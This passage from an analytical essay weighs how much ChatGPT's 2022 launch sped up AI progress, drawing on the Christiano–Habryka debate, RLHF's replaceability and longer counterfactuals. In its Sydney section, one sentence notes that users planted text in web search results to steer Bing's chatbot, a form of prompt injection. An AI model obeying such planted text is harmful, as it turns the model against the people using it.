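### Who would have led

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur studied markets with increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. He showed that small early events that look random can lock such a market in to one of several competing technologies, and that the winner isn't necessarily the most efficient.

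In an invented example of this mechanism, half of all customers prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each customer values their favourite 10 points more than the alternative, but each additional user adds one point to a technology's value. At first, everyone picks their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth at random. If A happens to get more than 10 users ahead, even customers who prefer B choose A, and from then on its lead only grows. Nothing about the customers or the technologies favoured A at the start. In a market without increasing returns, this early luck would have averaged out.

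OpenAI gained some advantages of this kind. Its users provided conversations it could learn from, its revenue and fame helped it raise money for chips, and many people came to call any chatbot "ChatGPT". In the podcast that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei said there was "a certain randomness" to how a few people ended up leading such fast-growing companies, and that the resulting concentration of power made him somewhat uncomfortable.

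But OpenAI did not lock in the whole market. Kahn (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, although Fortune noted that Claude had less brand recognition than ChatGPT. A business that uses a model through an API can switch to another fairly easily, and it gains little when others use the same model. Railways are a clearer case of increasing returns. *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the railways it connects with use the same one. Competitors also shared much of the benefit of OpenAI's success, because investors who had seen ChatGPT wanted to fund the next company like OpenAI.

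Even ChatGPT's lasting popularity with consumers may not be the kind of lock-in that worries economists. A FindLaw entry on path dependence reserves the term for cases where people stay with something although they know of a better alternative and could switch at modest cost. Nobody has shown that this is true of ChatGPT.

If ChatGPT had launched three months later, OpenAI would probably still have led, since it had the strongest model. If Bing had come first and succeeded, OpenAI might have become better known as Microsoft's supplier, and Microsoft would have had more of the public's loyalty and a stronger position in later negotiations. With a delay of a year or more, it is much harder to guess who would have led. Google would have had time to combine its laboratories, though it might not have seen a reason to.

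### What else could have differed

The chat window was only one way to sell a language model. Without ChatGPT, most people might have first met the technology as written answers in a search engine, or as a button in the software they used at work, as Sequoia had expected. Chat let people discover uses for themselves, an advantage that no company had planned. If companies had added AI to existing products one feature at a time, the public might have taken much longer to notice that one program could do so many things.

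The form of the first product may have mattered less in the long run. By February 2026, Amodei's interviewer had connected Claude to his email, calendar and files and was using it to write programs for analysing shares. Companies would have had reason to build such tools whichever product came first, because they are worth paying for.

A later launch would also have given researchers more time for safety work before competition intensified. Amodei has since complained of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which he says Anthropic's safety work makes harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). How much a few extra months would have helped depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023. If existing methods are largely sufficient, extra time changes little. If safety is achievable but takes a lot of work, extra time is valuable, provided someone uses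 it. If the problem is close to unsolvable, a few months would help mainly by giving researchers longer to discover this and warn others.

Waiting also carries a risk, because the models would have kept improving in private. John Schulman told Patel that, as systems become much more powerful, he would rather see companies release steadily better ones than hold them back and let "potential energy" build up. Altman did not want to introduce chat and GPT-4 together for similar reasons. A three-month delay would have added little to this risk, but two years of private progress could have produced a much greater shock.

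Regulators would have faced a similar trade-off if the first popular chatbot had arrived in 2024. The European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021, and its parliament and governments settled the main terms in December 2023, after a year of public argument about ChatGPT. The delay would have given them more time to write rules before the race began, but they would have had to write them without seeing what they were regulating. Governments that start writing rules only after a crisis or a surge of public interest would have gained nothing from the delay.

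The race also produced some of the opposition to it. In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter that called for a six-month moratorium on AI development and, according to Contrary Research, described companies as "locked in an out-of-control race". Few politicians or journalists would have paid attention to such a letter in the summer of 2022, when hardly anyone outside the industry had used a capable chatbot. Keeping a model private gave a company's researchers more time, but it also left voters unaware of what was coming.

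But public use was not enough to make people understand the technology. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, Amodei compared AI to a tsunami visible on the horizon that people were explaining away as "a trick of the light". He has an interest in persuading people that his products are powerful, but if he is right, an earlier or more dramatic launch would have led more people to use chatbots but might not have made governments act sooner.

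## Published estimates of how much the release mattered

Few people have tried to quantify ChatGPT's effect. The most detailed attempt is an online argument from early 2023 between Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong. They disagreed about how much investment the launch had caused and how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive because of it. Both admitted their figures were guesses, but they explained their reasoning, so we can compare their assumptions with what companies later spent.

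### Ten billion dollars of extra investment

The argument began with a claim by some people in AI safety that Christiano's research on RLHF had made language models more profitable and so brought dangerous ones closer. Christiano (2023) replied in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published on 25 January, eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. He argued that RLHF had made little difference to companies' income so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more valuable, but thought that by then it would also be "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it".

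In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka replied that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated the effect as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and credited most of it to RLHF. He also denied that the success would have happened anyway. By his count, a year and a half had passed since GPT-3's release, and no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he left out because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

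Habryka got two facts wrong. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was two and a half years, longer than he said, which helps his case because competitors had more time to produce a popular chatbot and didn't. But DeepMind had used RLHF for Sparrow, which it presented four months before he wrote. Sparrow is an imperfect counterexample because Geoffrey Irving, who led that work, had earlier run OpenAI's project to apply RLHF to language models, so Habryka could have excluded DeepMind for the same reason he excluded Anthropic.

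Christiano thought ChatGPT had a large effect because people badly underestimated what language models could already do. He thought something was going to correct that impression, "if not now then probably at the GPT-4 release". He could understand calling the launch destructive, but not treating the whole $10 billion as money that would never have arrived otherwise. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long. Bennett's forest fire example raises the same issue, since the rain only changed when the forest burned.

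Christiano traced the dispute to a lasting difference in outlook. He tends to think fundamentals decide how a technology develops, while Habryka thinks chance plays a larger role.

### From dollars to weeks

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once Habryka explained what he was counting as AI investment. He guessed that the total in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 5 percent of $200 billion and 2 percent of $500 billion. Christiano had assumed a narrower definition, and said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent.

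Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 percent increase in spending might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. As a rough check, if progress is proportional to spending, a year of such an increase would produce an extra 2 to 5 percent of a year's progress, or 1 to 2.6 weeks. The true figure should be lower, because extra money can't immediately produce more experienced researchers. Allowing for the launch's other effects, he estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

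Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go to companies trying to build AGI, and that a dollar spent this way would speed up its arrival three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications, such as a program that sorts invoices, did only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed directly at AGI.

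An example with invented numbers shows how a tenfold difference could produce a multiplier of three to five. Suppose the world spends $300 billion on AI, of which $30 billion goes to AGI research and $270 billion to applications. If a dollar of AGI research counts as much as ten dollars of applications, the weighted total is 30 × 10 + 270 = $570 billion. An extra $10 billion, half of it for AGI research, would raise the weighted total by 5 × 10 + 5 = $55 billion, or 9.6 percent, while raising raw spending by 3.3 percent. The multiplier is the ratio of these increases, about 2.9. If all the new money went to AGI research, it would be about 5.3.

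The multiplier alone could account for most of the gap between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which includes Habryka's entire range. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the competition between companies, which raises his average estimate. He later increased his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after UBS analysts reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users.

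GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have drawn people's attention to AI anyway, ChatGPT's launch started the race about 15 weeks early. His estimate then implies that AGI will arrive earlier by 7 to 27 percent of that head start, while Habryka's implies at least half and possibly all of it. The lower range fits better with the steady growth in training compute, which shows no break at the launch. But if GPT-4 had not caused a similar craze, the race could have started much more than 15 weeks later, and Habryka's figure would be easier to defend.

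### Why the effects need not add up

Christiano had another objection to the $10 billion. Investment in AI also depended on GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to pay and the quality of chips. He argued that if each of these received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

Habryka tried to show that his $10 billion figure for ChatGPT was consistent with total AI investment. He assumed that this investment varies by about 50 percent from year to year, or $100–250 billion, and that new products account for half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's share of that half would then be 8 to 20 percent, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years.

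Christiano then pointed out that variances have to add up to the whole, but effect sizes don't. The variance of a quantity is the average of its squared distances from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. When many independent factors affect investment, some raise it and others lower it, so their effects partly cancel. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is 100² = 10,000. A factor that moves investment by $10 billion in either direction has a variance of 10² = 100. A hundred such factors would therefore make up the whole variance, even though their separate effects add up to $1,000 billion.

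This correction strengthens Habryka's argument. On his assumptions, the total variance is between 100² and 250², and products account for half of it, or between 5,000 and 31,250. ChatGPT's share of that half is 100 divided by these numbers, or between 0.3 and 2 percent. A $10 billion effect therefore requires ChatGPT to have been much less exceptional than Habryka supposed.

But the rule applies only to independent factors, and AI companies watch each other closely. Another participant in the discussion noted that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total effect. If two people start a company that neither would have started alone, removing either one removes the company, so each gets credit for all of it. Preemption has the opposite result, since neither Suzy nor Billy made a difference to the bottle on a simple counterfactual test. A backup close behind ChatGPT would also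 reduce the launch's counterfactual effect, however much investment followed the launch.

### Whether RLHF was replaceable

Removing RLHF from history is a much larger change than removing the 30 November launch. If OpenAI had only cancelled the launch, it would still have known how to turn GPT-4 into an assistant. Without RLHF, the GPT-4 it released in March 2023 would also have needed some other kind of training. RLHF could therefore have been essential to ChatGPT's success even if the launch was easy to replace.

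Christiano was sure that somebody would eventually have developed RLHF. His main example was John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models because of GPT-3, so Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and a forceful argument that the work removed an obstacle to selling AI might have dissuaded him. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted to see laboratories without personal ties to Christiano's group adopt the method independently.

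They also disagreed about why earlier chatbots had failed. Habryka blamed the difficulty of stopping them from saying offensive things, a problem he thought RLHF made much easier to solve. Christiano blamed the weakness of the models. Meta's experience with BlenderBot partly supports both views, since its model was weak and its occasional offensive replies dominated the news coverage of it.

Comparing OpenAI's own models gives a partial test of how much reinforcement learning mattered. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model outputs that reviewers had rated most highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. One participant who used the models most days agreed, and had noticed a much larger improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Within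 a day of ChatGPT's release, another participant found it clearly better at conversation than text-davinci-002. But OpenAI may have changed the data as well as the method, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

It is also unclear what counts as RLHF. Some participants used the term for any training on answers that people had rated highly, which would include text-davinci-002. Christiano's claim that people would have found a substitute is much easier to defend if closely related methods count as substitutes. Schulman's later account supports this weaker claim. He told Patel that the repeated human corrections needed to replace reinforcement learning would look "a bit more like RL". Answers written entirely by humans are harder to learn from because they may be beyond what the model can produce.

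### Sydney as evidence

In February 2023, Habryka suggested that Bing's chatbot, Sydney, might be new evidence for his side of the argument. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, using ordinary supervised training on conversations. If so, Sydney was an example of what a company would get from the next best method, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable".

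One participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. The chatbot repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and early versions of LaMDA did not, although their makers hadn't used reinforcement learning either. Habryka found this plausible but was somewhat sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's. Gwern added that Sydney could search the web, and that some users were filling the search results with text meant to steer it. Ordinary benchmarks don't include such manipulation, so two models can score almost equally on them and still cause a company very different amounts of trouble.

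Gwern's point strengthens the general case for RLHF, because a company that releases a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers as well as its average ones. But Sydney is poor evidence. Gwern was guessing at its training method, Microsoft had hurried the launch against OpenAI's advice, and long conversations caused many of the worst replies. Sydney also proved viable, since Microsoft kept it running after limiting the length of conversations.

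Somebody would probably have found a method similar to RLHF within a few years, but this does not make Christiano's work unimportant. When a participant argued that research others would have done anyway must have had no net effect, someone, apparently Christiano, replied that "Doing things sooner matters a lot" and that most scientific work has this kind of effect. In a note he added later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.2 to 0.4 percent of four years is three to six days.

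### How the assumptions have aged

Habryka's guess that start-ups would receive about $100 billion in 2023 was very close to the $104 billion of private investment in AI companies that Stanford later counted. Adding the big cloud companies' $154 billion of capital expenditure brings the total to just under $260 billion, towards the lower end of his range. But the $154 billion includes every data centre and server they bought, and many had nothing to do with AI.

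The idea that ChatGPT would raise the total in 2023 has held up less well. Those two kinds of spending together fell by about 5 percent from 2022, while money moved from other technology to generative AI. The total might have fallen further without ChatGPT. However, the shift to generative AI was much easier to see than a change of 2 to 5 percent in the total.

We can also use the later figures to try Christiano's method of estimating how much money moved and by how much time. Private investment in generative AI was about $22 billion higher in 2023 than in 2022. If ChatGPT brought that increase forward by 15 weeks, it added about $6 billion during those weeks. Leaving out Microsoft's $10 billion, which the companies were already negotiating, reduces this to about $3.5 billion. These sums are the same order of magnitude as Habryka's $10 billion, though they exclude large companies' internal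 spending.

The estimate is far larger if the launch also made all later spending happen 15 weeks earlier. The extra spending by any date would then equal the spending of the previous 15 weeks, or about $210 billion at the rate the four largest spenders plan for 2026. Because spending keeps growing, the same shift adds more dollars each year, so a fixed sum like $10 billion becomes outdated. The $210 billion figure is probably much too high for ChatGPT's effect, since the cloud companies might have spent almost as much after a launch in March 2023.

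One participant doubted that large companies could spend so much so quickly. He imagined four of them investing $50 billion each, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary and an average salary of $300,000. Each would then need about 55,000 people, equal to a large part of its existing workforce. The calculation depended on AI companies needing staff in proportion to their equipment, but they turned out to need mostly chips and buildings. Such companies plan to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026.

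Christiano thought RLHF mattered little to income as of early 2023, but he expected its importance to grow. By May 2024, OpenAI's newest version of GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on an Elo scale, which under the usual formula means people would prefer it in about 64 percent of comparisons. Schulman told Patel that most of this gain came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Post-training includes better data and other methods as well as RLHF, but the gain suggests that turning a language model into an assistant had become commercially important.

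Habryka's concern about where the money would go looks sound, since much of the later investment went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both aim to build extremely capable general systems. He was even more worried that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race. It did, though many of them would probably have joined after a successful launch of GPT-4 anyway.

### Larger counterfactuals

Most estimates of much longer delays concern a different change to history, though people sometimes quote them as if they measured the importance of ChatGPT's launch.

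| Whose estimate | What would have been different | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | No release of ChatGPT | AGI one to four weeks later |
| Habryka, 2023 | No release of ChatGPT | AGI 8 to 16 weeks later |
| A forum commenter, 2023 | OpenAI had not bet on scaling and RLHF | Capabilities like ChatGPT's three to seven years later |
| Pichai, 2025 | OpenAI had not launched first | A Google chatbot perhaps a few months later |
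| A forum commenter, 2025 | No early warnings about superintelligence | AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025 |
| Amodei, 2026 | Anthropic had released Claude in 2022 | A race a few months earlier |
| Schulman, after leaving OpenAI | A small team had later knowledge in 2018 | GPT-3.5's abilities in 2018 or 2019 |

The estimate of three to seven years comes from a commenter in a discussion about whether OpenAI had done more harm than good. He asked when somebody else would have produced something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 or invested in RLHF. He thought few organisations could have made those bets and even fewer would have. He said he was only "eyeballing" the figure and asked others for better ones.

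The three-year estimate is probably too long for the technology alone. Google's work on Meena, published before GPT-3 came out, had given the company its own reason to build larger models. But Google was reluctant to release them, so the public might have waited several years for a product even if the technology had arrived sooner. In the same discussion, another commenter guessed that Google and others were only about six months from their own releases. That guess doesn't contradict the longer estimate, because it starts from 2022, after OpenAI had already made its bets.

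Schulman thinks that with full hindsight a few people could have built a model as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. He pointed to nanoGPT, a short program that one person wrote for training language models. But nanoGPT mainly shows that the code can be simple. Training a model the size of GPT-3 cost millions of dollars in 2020, and doing it earlier would have meant using slower chips. A well-funded laboratory could perhaps have found the computers, since OpenAI had asked Microsoft in 2017 for 10,000 servers to master a video game.

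In 2018, people did not know which project deserved the money. Schulman himself was not convinced by GPT-2, and he told Patel that he changed his team's direction only after GPT-3. If his claim is right, a technology can be possible for several years without anyone building it. This weakens the argument that somebody must launch a product soon after it becomes feasible, though less so for late 2022, when several companies had the models and knew how to train them.

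One essay imagines the most extreme alternative, in which nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. In this scenario, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who popularised fears about superintelligent AI, never influenced the founders of leading laboratories, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Cloud companies quietly sell language models as a way to cut office costs. Models reach the scale of GPT-3.5 only in 2025, but chips are much cheaper by then, so the companies catch up quickly. Microsoft, Google and Chinese companies hide their growing investments in internal budgets, and by 2028 powerful systems run much of the economy with few safeguards.

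The essay's author acknowledges that a story is not evidence, but argues that without safety-minded laboratories the race might have started later and left less time to prepare, because progress would have been faster once companies noticed what scaling could do. One reader thought such a world would look much more like ours, since chess computers and science fiction had already made people think about intelligent machines. The author replied that people too readily assume technology is predetermined, and noted that solar power had languished for two decades. Neither view is much help in judging the effect of the launch on 30 November 2022, because by then those laboratories existed and OpenAI had trained GPT-4.

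### Whether an early launch gave society more time

The essay's point about catching up is related to a common defence of ChatGPT's release, which is that an early public launch helped society prepare because people began to discuss AI and its risks while the systems were still fairly weak. On this view, the important interval is between when people start to prepare and when dangerous systems arrive, and a launch can lengthen it even if it also makes those systems arrive sooner.

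If the launch made the public take AI seriously *w* weeks earlier and brought AGI forward by *a* weeks, it added *w* − *a* weeks of preparation. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public 15 weeks later, *w* is 15. The launch then added 11 to 14 weeks under Christiano's estimate for *a*, while Habryka's gives a range from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one.

The commenter who proposed three to seven years described two simplified worlds with different values of *a*. In the first, AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, whatever companies release beforehand, so *a* is zero and every early product is a useful warning. In the second, progress depends on a series of insights, and reaching one earlier brings all the later ones forward by the same amount, so *a* equals *w* and nothing is gained. He thought the real world was closer to the second, though he applied the argument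 to OpenAI's work as a whole.

In another message quoted in that discussion, the sender argued that a company deserves little credit for good effects that would have happened without its release. The warning was one of these, because a later product would also have alarmed people, perhaps at the same stage of technical progress. The commenter who expected Google to be six months behind replied that a slower series of releases might have alarmed people less, because they would have got used to each small improvement. On that view, the quick succession of ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 helped. But a single launch in March 2023 could have been just as startling, and Altman had worried that it would be more so.

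The benefit to researchers of seeing a real system early is mostly separate from the effect of ChatGPT's launch. One participant argued that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, had produced many dead ends before language models existed. Even if he was right, researchers could already study such models before the launch, by using GPT-3 through OpenAI's API or downloading one of several other large models. The launch brought them more colleagues, money and public attention, but it also put their employers under greater pressure to release products.

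Christiano expected that most of the benefit of slowing AI down in 2022 would disappear later, because people would underestimate the technology for longer and then invest more suddenly once they realized. He would rather the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because at the lower price companies could quickly afford much larger ones. He also thought that most useful safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous.

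One reader objected that it would be better still if people learned what AI could do and then agreed not to rush ahead. He also doubted that more advanced systems would make safety work easier, since they would also help reckless developers and deserve less trust. Christiano's argument is strongest if no such agreement is possible and companies will spend heavily as soon as they see an opportunity. If governments or companies can slow down together, an earlier warning helps mainly by giving them longer to negotiate, and a few weeks in 2022 would have made little difference.
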